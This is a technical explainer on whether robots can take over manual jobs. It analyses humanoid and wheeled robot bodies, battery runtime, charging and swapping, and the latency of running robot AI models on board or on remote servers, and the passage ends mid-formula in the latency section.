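# Robots and manual work: batteries, off-body computing, remote control and the feasibility of automating physical jobs

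## The question and the parts of a working robot

Manual work is paid work that requires someone to move, handle or alter physical things on site, such as stocking shelves, wiring buildings or repairing pumps. Machines do some of it, mostly in factories, but people still do most of it. AI systems, meanwhile, have taken on much of the work that needs only a computer. If this trend continued until an AI could do any job that a person can do from a laptop, what would still keep it from doing manual work?

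General AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work of a remote human worker at a competitive cost. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also includes cost in the definition, and judged in August 2026 that the systems then available were not close to meeting it. The robot body is the machine's frame, motors, sensors, hands and power supply, as distinct from the software that controls it.

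Most manual jobs involve a good deal of cognitive work. A pump technician listens to the motor, reads the pressure gauge and concludes that a seal has worn out. An AI could do this through a phone's camera and microphone. But the technician then has to free a rusted bolt without snapping it and press the new seal into place. To do that, the AI needs either a robot body at the pump or a person to follow its instructions.

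### Arms, wheels and legs

The standard factory robot is an arm on a fixed base, typically used for tasks such as spot-welding car bodies. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body, counted a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, after factories installed more than 600,000 that year. Even so, manufacturing has only 152 robots per 10,000 employees worldwide. South Korea has the most, with 1,066 per 10,000.

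These arms are strong and precise, but they need surroundings that suit them. In *Robots That Rove*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1984) explained that an arm on an assembly line meets nearly identical conditions again and again, so a special gripper and a narrow routine make more economic sense than a more expensive general method. For most of their history the arms had no vision, and, as Binder notes, someone had to program every motion in advance.

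A mobile manipulator is a robot that can move around and handle objects. The simplest kind has one or two arms on a wheeled base, and an everyday task for it is collecting items from stockroom shelves along a flat floor. Travel makes control much harder because it exposes the robot to surprises that a fixed arm rarely meets. Moravec imagined a robot that must go down a hall to the third door and fetch a cup. Posters and poor light keep its door detector from spotting the second door, so it miscounts and heads through the fourth, which opens onto a stairwell.

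A humanoid is a robot with roughly human size, arms and upper body, on legs or on a wheeled base, so some humanoids are also wheeled mobile manipulators. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) counts only robots with two legs and dexterous hands as full humanoids, and classes wheeled or stationary upper bodies as partial ones. An everyday task for a legged humanoid is carrying a bin of goods through a warehouse that has steps and narrow aisles. The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik aim to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids into warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

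Humanoid robots are attractive because workplaces already fit the human shape. Doors, stairs, shelves and hand tools are built for a body of a certain height and reach, and a machine with the same proportions can use them without a costly refit. Liu and colleagues add that recordings of people at work can help train a humanoid, whereas most other robots have no comparable stock of examples. According to Process Online's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026*, the International Federation of Robotics also considers humanoids promising for jobs that demand flexibility, but says they have yet to prove their reliability and efficiency.

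A humanoid robot, however, needs many joints in its legs and hands, and each joint adds parts that cost money and can fail. A legged robot uses energy to balance even when it is standing idle, its motors and processors produce heat in a cramped body, and it can fall over. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected the first general-purpose robots to roll on wheels because legs consumed too much power, and proposed wheels on long suspensions that could be lifted one at a time to climb stairs. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks, a cofounder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, expects plenty of robots called humanoids within fifteen years, but predicts that they will look like neither today's humanoids nor people.

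### Moravec's paradox

Early robotics suggested that perception and movement are harder to automate than reasoning, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that computers could reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers comparatively easily, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. The claim grew out of laboratory work. Moravec (1998) recalled that at Stanford in 1978, a computer needed hours to match the views from a robot's two eyes, while human vision does vastly more every tenth of a second. The Stanford Cart, a camera on wheels controlled by a mainframe computer, took about five hours to cross a large room, stopping to calculate for about 15 minutes before each metre. By 1991, two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon University played chess among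 the world's top 100 players, but someone had to type in the moves. Moravec wrote that the best robotics could offer for moving the pieces was "a complex and unreliable machine".

Moravec's explanation was that animals have survived by seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have evolved to do both very efficiently. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old, and people didn't notice how badly they do it because until recently they had no competition. In 1991, Moravec estimated that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

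Moravec's paradox may not be a reliable guide to the future. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and those that are hopeless for both. That leaves the tasks on which the two differ, so a negative correlation between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines is bound to appear. The history of computer vision also counts against treating the paradox as a law. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, points out that machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. That delay of some sixty years fits the paradox, but researchers solved the problem quickly once they combined neural networks with fast graphics processors.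 The paradox describes the order in which some well-known problems were solved, but it does not predict when the rest will be.

### One box, from shelf to cart

A simple job shows what a robot has to get right. Suppose that a legged humanoid must take a 10-kilogram box from a shelf and set it on a cart a few steps away. (The figures for the box, its grip and the robot's power use below are round numbers for illustration.)

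The job begins with sensors, including cameras in the robot's head. Liu and colleagues recommend mounting the cameras at about human eye level on a neck that can turn and tilt. They also recommend fine depth measurement between 0.3 and 1 metre away, where the hands work, and a wider view for hazards near the feet. Encoders measure the angle of each joint, and an inertial sensor measures tilt and acceleration. Together, these sensors let the software work out where the hands are in relation to the box. The camera images are arrays of numbers, and the software has to find the edges of the box in them. Many current programs for handling objects fail when the camera angle differs from the angles in their training data.

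Deciding what to do depends on the AI model and on the computer that runs it, which may be in the robot or elsewhere. Liu and colleagues distinguish three functions. Reasoning determines whether this is the right box and whether the view is good enough to proceed. Planning breaks the job into walking, reaching, lifting, turning and lowering. Execution turns each of these steps into movement. Language models have helped robots considerably with reasoning and planning, but examples of physical movement are scarcer than text. In *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the founders of Dexory, which makes 60-foot warehouse robots, say that AI for the physical world lags far behind digital AI because it lacks such data.

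Latency is the delay between sensing something and acting on it, including computing time and any time data spend on a network. A second of latency does little harm while the software is choosing a box, but it can do serious harm once the robot has lifted it, because a falling object drops about 5 centimetres in the first tenth of a second and about 20 centimetres in the first two tenths.

Movement depends on the motors, the gears and the control software that adjusts them many times a second. Engineers measure range of movement in degrees of freedom, the independent ways a joint or machine can move. An elbow that only bends has one, and a neck that turns and tilts has two. An arm needs six to put a box at any point within reach and at any angle: three for position and three for orientation. A seventh lets the elbow swing clear of the shelf while the hand stays still. The legs also help with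 the lift, because the weight of the box pulls the robot forward as soon as it leaves the shelf, and the whole body has to lean back to compensate. A robot on a broad wheeled base needs to compensate much less.

The grip depends on the hands and their sense of touch. If the robot squeezes the box between two palms, friction has to carry the weight, and each palm must press with a force of at least

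N = mg / 2μ

where m is the mass of the box, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and μ is the coefficient of friction, a measure of how well the palm holds on cardboard. With a coefficient of 0.5, each palm has to press with 98 newtons, about the force needed to hold up a 10-kilogram weight. If dust on the cardboard halves the coefficient, the necessary force doubles, and a flimsy box may buckle before the grip is firm enough. Cameras are little help at this point because the hands cover the surfaces that matter. The robot has to rely on force and touch sensors, and here people have a large advantage: a human hand contains 17,000 receptors for light touch alone, as Fortune (2026) reported in an article on Brooks's criticism of humanoids.

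All the parts described so far draw power from the battery. A watt is a rate of energy use, and a watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, so a robot that draws 500 watts empties a 1,000-watt-hour battery in two hours. Very little of that energy goes into lifting the box. Raising 10 kilograms by one metre takes 98 joules, or about 0.027 watt-hours. If the job takes 20 seconds at 500 watts, the robot uses some 2.8 watt-hours, about a hundred times as much. The rest is used to carry and balance the robot's own body and run its electronics, or is lost as heat. Liu and colleagues identify the motors and graphics processors as the main consumers of energy. They also describe a trade-off in which a larger AI model may control the robot better but drains the battery sooner and needs more cooling, which itself adds weight and uses power.

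If the box starts to slip, touch sensors have to detect the movement and the controller has to tighten the grip within a fraction of a second. If the box falls anyway, the planning software has to recognize the failure, find the box on the floor and start again from a position that may never have come up in training. If a foot slips, the robot must take a quick step to keep its balance or fall in a way that protects its expensive parts, which requires a sturdy frame as well as good control. When all of this fails, a person has to come and help.

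Buyers tolerate very few such visits. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) reports that industrial customers in the 1990s routinely rejected mobile robots that got stuck in a corner or wandered off after a month of flawless operation, but accepted six months between missteps. A robot that moved one box a minute, eight hours a day and five days a week, would handle about 62,000 boxes in six months. At this pace, even a 99.9 per cent success rate, which would be superb in a laboratory, would mean a failure roughly every two working days. Each failure would need a person unless the robot could recover by itself.

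In the same essay, Moravec held that engineers could already build bodies adequate for manual work, and that the missing part was the artificial mind. The central disagreement is still whether today's robots are of little use because of poor control or because of poor bodies. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra leans towards control, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee points to hands, energy use, reliability and the cost of repair. Binder also leans towards control, and expects a general AI to be able to operate machinery.

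## Batteries: how long a robot can work, and how swapping and charging extend it

Most humanoids that manufacturers sell or have announced run for one and a half to four hours on a charge, while a factory shift lasts about eight. Energy use was one of Timothy B. Lee's objections to today's robot bodies, and arithmetic can largely settle how serious this limit is.

Runtime is how long a robot works on one battery charge under a stated load. It equals the battery's usable energy divided by the robot's average power draw:

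T = E / P

A robot can't use all of its battery's rated capacity. A robot with a 2-kilowatt-hour pack might keep a tenth of the pack's capacity in reserve to protect the cells and leave enough power to sit down safely. The remaining 1.8 kilowatt-hours would last 3.6 hours at 500 watts. Once the cells had aged to 80 per cent of their original capacity, the robot would run for 2.9 hours. The load matters even more, because a robot standing at a bench may draw half as much power as one carrying boxes across a warehouse.

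### Where the power goes

Manufacturers seldom publish the power that their humanoids draw, but two research teams have recently measured it on small ones. Deniz, Vega and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1*, studied a Chinese humanoid about 1.3 metres tall. The whole robot drew 135 watts while it stood with its arms at rest. The team then moved the left arm, which carried nothing but its own hand, along hundreds of different paths and recorded the change in power. They used 897 of these movements to fit a formula and another 46, at new speeds, to test it. For each joint, the extra power is

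P = τω + bΔτ² + c|ω| + dω²

where τ is the torque (turning force) at the joint, ω is its speed, Δτ² is the change in squared torque compared with the resting posture, and b, c and d are constants for that joint. The first term is mechanical power, the second is heat in the motor windings, and the last two are friction. A further small term covers joints that move together.

Moving the arm changed the robot's power draw by between −5 and +27 watts. The draw fell when the arm reached a posture that took less torque to hold up against gravity. In the test movements, heat in the motor windings accounted for 42 per cent of the arm's extra power, speed-dependent friction for 38 per cent and mechanical work for only 10 per cent. Vigorous arm work uses more power than these tests show, because Deniz and colleagues excluded 104 movements in which the legs were working hard to steady the body. Even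 so, light arm work adds little to the power the robot uses just standing switched on.

Walking adds more to a robot's power draw. In *X2-N*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a 30.7-kilogram robot that can walk on flat feet or turn its ankles and roll on wheels, which let them compare legs and wheels on the same body. They measured power at the battery over 160 metres of indoor floor for each gait and speed.

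| Activity | Robot | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Unitree G1 | 135 W |
| Moving one empty arm | Unitree G1 | 5 W less to 27 W more than standing |
| Standing | X2-N | 74 W |
| Rolling with straight knees, 0.45–1.1 m/s | X2-N | 94–111 W |
| Walking, 0.25–0.41 m/s | X2-N | 128–173 W |

Engineers compare such figures by cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by weight times distance. It has no units, and a lower number is better. Ning and colleagues report 1.0 to 1.7 for walking and 0.3 to 0.7 for rolling, but these values overstate the advantage of wheels. They include the 74 watts that the robot draws when it stands still. The walking robot moved much more slowly than its commanded speeds of 0.4 to 1 metre per second, so it used more of this standing energy per metre. The speeds in the table are derived from the energy and power that the team recorded.

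A fairer comparison uses the two runs with the closest actual speeds and subtracts the standing load. Walking at 0.41 metres per second then takes 54 watts and rolling at 0.45 takes 20, which gives costs of transport of 0.43 and 0.15. Across all the runs, the corrected cost of transport is 0.43 to 0.97 for walking and 0.11 to 0.15 for rolling. The robot drew 111 watts instead of 94 when it rolled with bent knees at the lowest speed, because its motors had to hold the knees in place.

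These measurements can be used to estimate roughly how much power a human-sized, 90-kilogram robot needs. X2-N uses about 2.4 watts per kilogram to stand and the G1 almost 4, so 300 watts is a reasonable allowance for standing, sensors, ordinary computing and light arm work. Walking adds 220 watts if the robot averages 0.5 metres per second over the shift with a corrected cost of transport of 0.5, bringing the total to about 520 watts. Running a large AI model on board could add about 100 watts more.

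Boston Dynamics' specification sheet for the Atlas humanoid, *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2025), provides a check on this estimate. Atlas weighs 90 kilograms, runs for four hours on a battery and charges in an hour and a half from a 110-volt supply. The sheet does not give the battery's capacity, but an ordinary 15-amp American outlet can deliver at most about 2.5 kilowatt-hours in that time, which would limit the robot's average power use over four hours to about 620 watts.

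The same sheet lists a battery life of only two hours for heavy lifting, so heavy lifting must double the average power. Raising the load accounts for very little of the extra power, as with the box lifted onto the cart. A motor has to produce torque just to hold a box still, and doubling the torque quadruples the heat in its windings.

### How a human worker compares

People and robots use fairly similar amounts of power. A person doing moderately hard physical work burns about 300 to 400 watts of food energy, and a daily diet of 2,500 kilocalories contains 2.9 kilowatt-hours. A person's cost of transport when walking is around 0.2 after subtracting resting metabolism, and X2-N's is only about twice as high.

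Workers and robots differ most in how much energy they can store. A kilogram of body fat holds about 9 kilowatt-hours, some fifty times as much as a kilogram of robot battery. A worker can therefore skip lunch and still finish the shift, while a robot stops when its battery is empty. The rates at which they take in energy are similar. Eating a 700-kilocalorie lunch in half an hour supplies energy at 1.6 kilowatts, about what Atlas can draw from a wall socket.

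But people need far more time off than robots. A full-time worker works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, for reasons that have little to do with running out of energy. Liu and colleagues suggest that schedules in shared workplaces allow for human rest as well as for charging and cooling the robots.

### What a heavier battery buys

The obvious way to extend runtime is to fit a bigger battery. The robot then has to carry it, which uses some of the added energy. Let e be the usable energy per kilogram of battery, m_b the battery's mass and m0 the mass of the rest of the robot. The battery holds e·m_b. The robot draws a fixed power P0 whether or not it moves, plus a power for travel that equals the cost of transport C (without the standing load) times weight times speed v. Dividing energy by power gives

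T = e·m_b / (P0 + C·g·v·(m0 + m_b))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The table below takes 180 watt-hours per kilogram for e, 80 kilograms for m0 and 300 watts for P0. The columns differ in how far and how expensively the robot moves.

| Battery mass | Rolling at 0.5 m/s (C = 0.15) | Walking at 0.5 m/s (C = 0.5) | Walking at 1 m/s (C = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 2.5 h | 1.8 h | 0.8 h |
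| 10 kg | 4.9 h | 3.5 h | 1.5 h |
| 20 kg | 9.6 h | 6.6 h | 2.8 h |
| 30 kg | 14.2 h | 9.5 h | 3.9 h |

Doubling the battery from 10 to 20 kilograms nearly doubles the runtime in every column. Diminishing returns set in only with very large packs. As m_b grows without limit, T approaches e/(C·g·v), which is 73 hours for the middle column and 18 hours for the right-hand one. The formula slightly overestimates runtime, because a heavier robot also needs more power to stand. But even if the standing load rose in proportion to total weight, the limit for the middle column would be about 31 hours. It is therefore physically possible for a humanoid to work a full shift on one charge. In the middle column, eight hours takes a battery of about 25 kilograms.

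The first practical reason not to build a robot with a larger battery is that it could carry less. Atlas can carry 30 kilograms for sustained periods. If its battery weighed 15 kilograms more and the frame stayed the same, it could carry only half as much. A stronger frame would restore the payload, but it would also make the robot heavier, more expensive and more dangerous if it fell on someone.

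Fire safety is another reason to keep packs small. A lithium cell damaged by a fall or a manufacturing fault can overheat and make neighbouring cells overheat too, and a 25-kilogram pack contains two and a half times as much material to burn as a 10-kilogram one. Cells with lithium iron phosphate cathodes tolerate abuse better than the common nickel-based cells, but they store roughly a third less energy per kilogram.

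Heat probably limits how hard a robot can work more than how long. Nearly all of the 520 watts becomes heat inside the robot, and Atlas is sealed against dust and water, so it cannot cool its electronics by blowing outside air over them. Ning and colleagues list overheated joints among the causes of failure when X2-N changed repeatedly between feet and wheels. But motors and electronics probably reach a steady temperature well within the first few hours, so a robot that can stay cool for four hours should be able to stay cool for eight.

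### Better cells and faster charging

Runtime rises in direct proportion to e, so cells that store more energy per kilogram would extend it without adding weight. Nickel-based lithium-ion cells store about 250 to 300 watt-hours per kilogram, which the casing, wiring and reserve reduce to about the 180 used above. The American manufacturer Amprius sells cells with silicon anodes that reach 450. With the same proportional losses, a 10-kilogram pack of them would run the walking robot in the middle column for 5.6 hours instead of 3.5. Solid-state cells, which replace the flammable liquid between the electrodes with a solid, may bring a similar gain and reduce the fire risk. The carmaker XPeng announced in 2025 that its Iron humanoid would use them. Sodium-ion cells store less energy, but they cost little and tolerate cold. CATL, the world's largest battery maker, gives 175 watt-hours per kilogram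 for its version.

Charging speed has improved more than energy content. According to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *BYD unveils world’s fastest-charging battery* (2026), BYD introduced a car battery in March 2026 that charges from 10 to 97 per cent in nine minutes. At −20 °C, it charges from 20 to 97 per cent in 12 minutes. Charging a car battery this fast requires a very powerful charger, but a robot's battery is about forty times smaller, so its charger can be proportionally less powerful.

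Agility Robotics has designed its next humanoid around fast charging. Digit 5 (also called Digit v5) weighs 129 kilograms, lifts 22.7 kilograms, and runs for 90 minutes after a nine-minute charge, according to 智东西's report on its September launch, *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). The cells come from the British company Nyobolt. In ordinary lithium-ion cells, lithium enters a graphite anode during charging, and if it arrives too quickly it forms metal on the surface, which reduces capacity and can cause a short circuit. Nyobolt's anodes contain niobium compounds that take up lithium much faster. They generally store less energy per kilogram, but a robot that can recharge in nine minutes doesn't need to carry as much energy.

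The charger has to deliver ten times the robot's average working power, plus losses. If Digit 5 draws 700 watts, its charger must supply about 7 kilowatts, as much as a home charger for an electric car. If 5 per cent of that power turned into heat in an uncooled 8-kilogram pack, the pack would warm by more than 20 °C during nine minutes of charging. A hundred robots taking turns would need about ten such chargers.

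Frequent charging also wears out cells. A robot that works for 90 minutes and charges for nine, around the clock, goes through more than 14 cycles a day and 5,300 a year. A conventional pack that lasts 2,000 full cycles would wear out in less than five months, so the economics of the design depend on cycle life. Nyobolt advertises 25,000 cycles, which would last nearly five years at the same rate, but that is a general claim for its technology. IT之家's *充电9分钟工作90分钟，人形机器人要忙起来了* (2026) notes that the October announcement about Digit 5 gave neither a battery capacity nor a cycle life.

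### Charging in place or swapping

Availability is the share of scheduled time in which a robot is able to work. If charging is the only interruption and the robot has to wait for it, availability is

A = T / (T + T_c)

where T_c is the charging time. With the Atlas figures, this gives 4/5.5, or 73 per cent, and 2/3.5, or 57 per cent, under heavy lifting.

Atlas can also walk to a station and swap its own battery. The swap takes three minutes, compared with an hour and a half for charging, and raises availability to 99 per cent, or 98 per cent with heavy lifting. If walking to the station and back took another three minutes, availability would still be 98 per cent, or 95 per cent with heavy lifting.

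Swapping requires spare batteries. A set runs a robot for four hours and takes one and a half hours to charge, so each robot needs an average of 1 + 1.5/4, or about 1.4 sets. Under heavy lifting a set lasts only two hours, so each robot needs 1 + 1.5/2, or 1.75 sets. A robot working alone needs two sets, but eight robots can share 11, or 14 if they all lift heavy loads.

If robots charge in place, an employer needs 11 of them to keep eight working at all times, or 14 for heavy lifting. With swapping, it needs three to six extra batteries instead of three to six extra robots. Even at $500 per kilowatt-hour, several times what carmakers pay, a 2-kilowatt-hour battery costs $1,000. A humanoid costs far more, so swapping is much cheaper wherever robots work around the clock.

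Swapping batteries adds another way for a robot to fail. Under heavy lifting, Atlas would swap batteries nearly 12 times a day. If 99.9 per cent of swaps succeeded, one robot would have a failed swap about every 12 weeks, but a fleet of 100 would have about one a day. Each failure might leave a robot without power until someone came. The station can reduce this risk by always holding the battery in exactly the same place, which makes the swap much easier than most handling tasks.

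### Ratings for current robots

Other companies have developed similar solutions. In 2025, UBTech, a manufacturer in Shenzhen, demonstrated its Walker S2 robot swapping its own battery in about three minutes. The robot has two batteries, so one can supply power while it replaces the other. UBTech rates it for about two hours of walking or four of standing.

Galbot's wheeled S1 is rated for much longer, at eight hours. That figure comes from laboratory tests at an average speed of 60 per cent, so runtime in a factory will depend on the work (Gonzales, 2026, *Galbot’s S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours*). The S1 also swaps its own batteries. CATL, which supplies them, says the robot already moves and picks materials on CATL's battery production lines. The payload is less certain, because CATL gives 50 kilograms for both arms together but Galbot's specifications list 30.

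Digit's ratings can mislead because some give the working time per charge and others the total per day. The Robot Report lists a 16-hour operating time for Digit 4. This must be the daily total with charging breaks, because Digit 4 works for two minutes per minute of charging, and two thirds of a day is 16 hours. Digit 5 works for ten minutes per minute of charging, which gives almost 22 hours a day, in line with the company's target of more than 20.

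| Robot | Rated runtime per charge | How it restores power | Working hours per day implied by the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 4 h, or 2 h with heavy lifting | 3-minute swap | 23.7, or 23.4 |
| Walker S2 | 4 h standing, 2 h walking | Swap in about 3 minutes | 23.7, or 23.4 |
| Galbot S1 | 8 h in the laboratory | Swap by the robot | Close to 24 if the swap takes minutes |
| Digit 4 | Two minutes per minute of charging | Charging in place | 16 |
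| Digit 5 | 1.5 h | 9-minute charge | 21.8 |

All the numbers in the table are ratings or design targets, not workplace measurements, and actual use can be quite different. At a factory run by the auto-parts maker Schaeffler, an earlier Digit works two four-hour shifts a day with a charging break between them. That is half of what the 16-hour figure would allow, though the factory's own schedule may be the reason. Digit 5 has no working record yet. *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) reported in August that the first units would reach customers in December 2026, but by October, IT之家's report put the early trials in the first half of 2027.

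### Do batteries block automation?

In a factory or warehouse, a robot can work more hours a week than a person, even if it has to stop to charge. The worst case above, an Atlas that lifts heavy loads and waits for every charge, is still available for 57 per cent of the week, or 96 hours, more than twice a full-time worker's 40. If it worked as fast as a person, it would do more than two people's jobs without a spare battery.

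Batteries are a bigger concern where work stops at night. Starting an eight-hour day fully charged, the same Atlas would work for two hours, charge for an hour and a half, work for two, charge again and work for the final hour. It would miss three hours of work, and the people beside it would have to wait or work around the gaps. With light work, it would miss only one and a half hours. With a second battery to swap in, it would not have to stop to charge in either case.

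Many factory robots could do without long runtimes. A robot that stays at one machine can draw power from a cable, as fixed arms do. Cables are a nuisance for robots that walk about, since they tangle and trip people, but these robots could charge through contacts at their workstations. Atlas charges about 2.7 times as fast as it uses energy in ordinary work. If it spent 27 per cent of its time working at a bench with such contacts, and the supply could run the robot and charge it at once, it would never have to stop to recharge. Heavy lifting would raise the share to 43 per cent.

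Wheels reduce the demand for power further. Rolling takes little energy, and a robot with a broad wheeled base can lock its joints and stand using very little power. The base also has room for a heavy battery, whose weight sits low and makes the robot more stable. Much of the power problem therefore comes from choosing legs, which make sense only where there are stairs, steps or rough ground.

Such ground is common outdoors, where power may also be harder to get. Large construction sites usually have a temporary electricity supply. Ten humanoids using 520 watts each consume about 42 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour shift. With charging losses they need about 6 kilowatts, which a portable generator can supply. The swap station would have to withstand dust and rain and be moved as the building grows. This is inconvenient, but builders already bring in machines that use much more power.

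On a farm, the main problem with recharging is the distance to the charger. If the charger is one kilometre from the field and the robot travels at 1 metre per second, the round trip takes 33 minutes, more than a quarter of a two-hour charge. A vehicle that brings charged batteries to the edge of the field would save most of that time, but the farm would have to buy and run another machine. In winter, cold also reduces the energy that batteries can deliver. Boston Dynamics specifies operation down to −20 °C, but does not say how long the battery lasts at that temperature.

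Powering a robot for remote repairs is easier when a road leads to the job, because a technician's van has to make the trip anyway. An electric van with a 75-kilowatt-hour battery holds enough energy for well over 100 hours of robot work, provided it keeps enough charge to drive home.

The battery becomes a firm limit only when a robot has to work away from the vehicle for many hours, for example to clear trees on a mountainside or search a collapsed building. Two spare batteries, at about 11 kilograms each, would give Atlas up to 12 hours of light work, but they would take up about 22 of the 30 kilograms it can carry for sustained periods. Petrol provides far more energy per kilogram than batteries, even after the losses of a small engine. Boston Dynamics tried a petrol engine in the LS3, a four-legged pack robot, but the US Marine Corps shelved it in 2015 because the engine was too loud.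 An engine might still suit some work on a mountainside, where noise matters less than on a patrol, but the exhaust would rule it out in a tunnel or under rubble.

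## Where the computing sits: on the robot, nearby or in a data centre

A robot's AI model can run on a computer inside its body or off-body, on a server in the same building or in a distant data centre. Off-body computation reduces the robot's weight and power use and allows a much larger model, but camera images and movement commands have to cross a network.

The idea of keeping a robot's main computer off its body is almost as old as mobile robots. In the 1970s a mainframe steered the Stanford Cart by radio, because no computer that powerful would fit on it. In the early 1990s Masayuki Inaba at the University of Tokyo deliberately designed robots this way. His "remote-brained" robots had light bodies that carried cameras, motors and a radio link to large computers elsewhere in the laboratory. In 2010 James Kuffner, then at Google, introduced the term "cloud robotics" for robots that use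 data centres over the internet, where they can also share maps and learned skills.

### Control loops at several speeds

How much delay a robot can tolerate depends on what the computer is controlling. Balance tolerates the least. A standing humanoid is like an upside-down pendulum, and once it starts to tip, its lean grows over a time t by a factor of roughly

e^(t/τ), with τ = √(h/g)

where h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 0.9 metres, τ is 0.3 seconds. If the controller corrects the posture every millisecond, the lean grows by only 0.3 per cent between corrections. If a correction arrives 100 milliseconds late, the lean has grown by about 40 per cent, and a one-second network failure would put the robot on the floor. Grip is nearly as urgent, because a slipping box soon falls, but choosing the next step of a job can usually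 wait a second.

The American company Figure therefore uses separate neural networks for different speeds in its humanoids. In *Helix*, a large network interprets the scene and the spoken instruction seven to nine times a second. A much smaller one controls the upper body and runs 200 times a second, according to technical notes on *Helix*. *Slow Token, Fast Action* describes a third network, which Figure added in January 2026 with Helix 02. This network controls balance and posture, runs 1,000 times a second and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

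| Function | Typical rate | Time between updates | Can it depend on a network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance and posture | 1,000 a second | 1 ms | No |
| Arm and hand movement | 200 a second | 5 ms | Only with movements stored in advance |
| Interpreting the scene | 7–9 a second | 110–140 ms | Yes, if the connection is fast |
| Choosing the next step | Every few seconds | Seconds | Yes |

The hardest component to place is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. It is often too large to run quickly on the robot, but running it elsewhere can add a delay that spoils the movements.

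### The latency budget

The delay between an event and the robot's response is a sum:

T = t_camera + t_encoding + t_network + t_inference + t_actuation

The delay consists of the age of the camera image, the time to prepare it for the model, the time for data to travel to the server and back, the model's computing time, and the time the motors take to respond.

Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) reports measurements for much of this delay. The company, which develops AI models for robots, used a model with 3 billion parameters, running on a server, to control a mobile robot. The model took 97 milliseconds, the network 21, resizing the images 11 and other steps about 10, for a total of about 139. If the camera takes 30 images a second, the latest image is on average 17 milliseconds old. If the motors also need 20 milliseconds to respond, the total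 delay is about 176 milliseconds. An item on a conveyor moving at 0.5 metres per second travels about 9 centimetres in that time.

The network accounts for only 21 milliseconds, or an eighth, of that delay. Moving the model onto the robot would therefore reduce the delay only if the onboard computer were less than 21 milliseconds slower than the server.

The difference is usually larger. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) calculated the lowest possible delay for π0, a Physical Intelligence model, on different hardware. They treated network time as a fixed delay plus the amount of data divided by the bandwidth. Jetson Thor is Nvidia's computer for robots, and the B100 is one of its data-centre processors.

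| Where the model runs | Connection | Calculated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor on the robot | None | 53 ms |
| B100 nearby | Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms |
| B100 nearby | 5G | 28 ms |
| B100 nearby | 4G | 73 ms |
| B100 in a data centre | Wired, fast route | 23 ms |
| B100 in a data centre | 4G, slow route | 273 ms |

Real systems are slower than calculated. When Jiang and colleagues compared their method with a carefully tuned program on a desktop graphics card, the program ran at 73 to 83 per cent of the calculated speed. The network figures also leave out congestion.

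Better software can narrow the gap between robot and server. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 models on a Jetson Thor, where one call took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds. Model size explained only 9 per cent of the variation. The number of steps a model must perform in sequence mattered far more, and the slowest model generated its movements as 208 successive pieces of text. By optimizing the software and storing the model's numbers less precisely, the team made π0.5, the successor to π0, run 7.2 times as fast on the same computer.

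### Computing the next movement during the current one

Most current models output an action chunk, a short sequence of movements for the robot to carry out. Physical Intelligence's chunks contain 50 actions and last one second. In the simplest arrangement, the robot finishes a chunk, stops, waits for the model to produce the next one and starts again. These pauses waste time and can spoil the movement, because they don't occur in the training data.

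The alternative is to start computing the next chunk while the robot is carrying out the current one. If the new chunk takes three control steps to arrive, its first three actions are already out of date, and the robot skips them. But the remaining actions may not fit the movement in progress. If the old chunk takes the arm to the left of a cup and the new one takes it to the right, switching halfway can cause a violent jerk.

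Physical Intelligence's solution, real-time chunking, fixes the actions the robot will carry out during the delay and has the model generate later actions to match, much as image software fills a hole in a photograph. The company tested it on six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable, with ten attempts at each. Adding 200 milliseconds of delay, for a total of more than 300, did not slow the robot. The same delay slowed it considerably when it paused between chunks of actions instead.

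Chunking hides the pause, but the robot is still acting on an old image. Wen, Xu and colleagues measured how much this matters when objects move. In Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, a simulated arm controlled by π0.5 worked on moving targets with delays of up to 250 milliseconds. If the robot carries out H actions from each chunk and the model takes L control steps to compute one, the average age of the image behind an action is

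s = (H − 1)/2 + L

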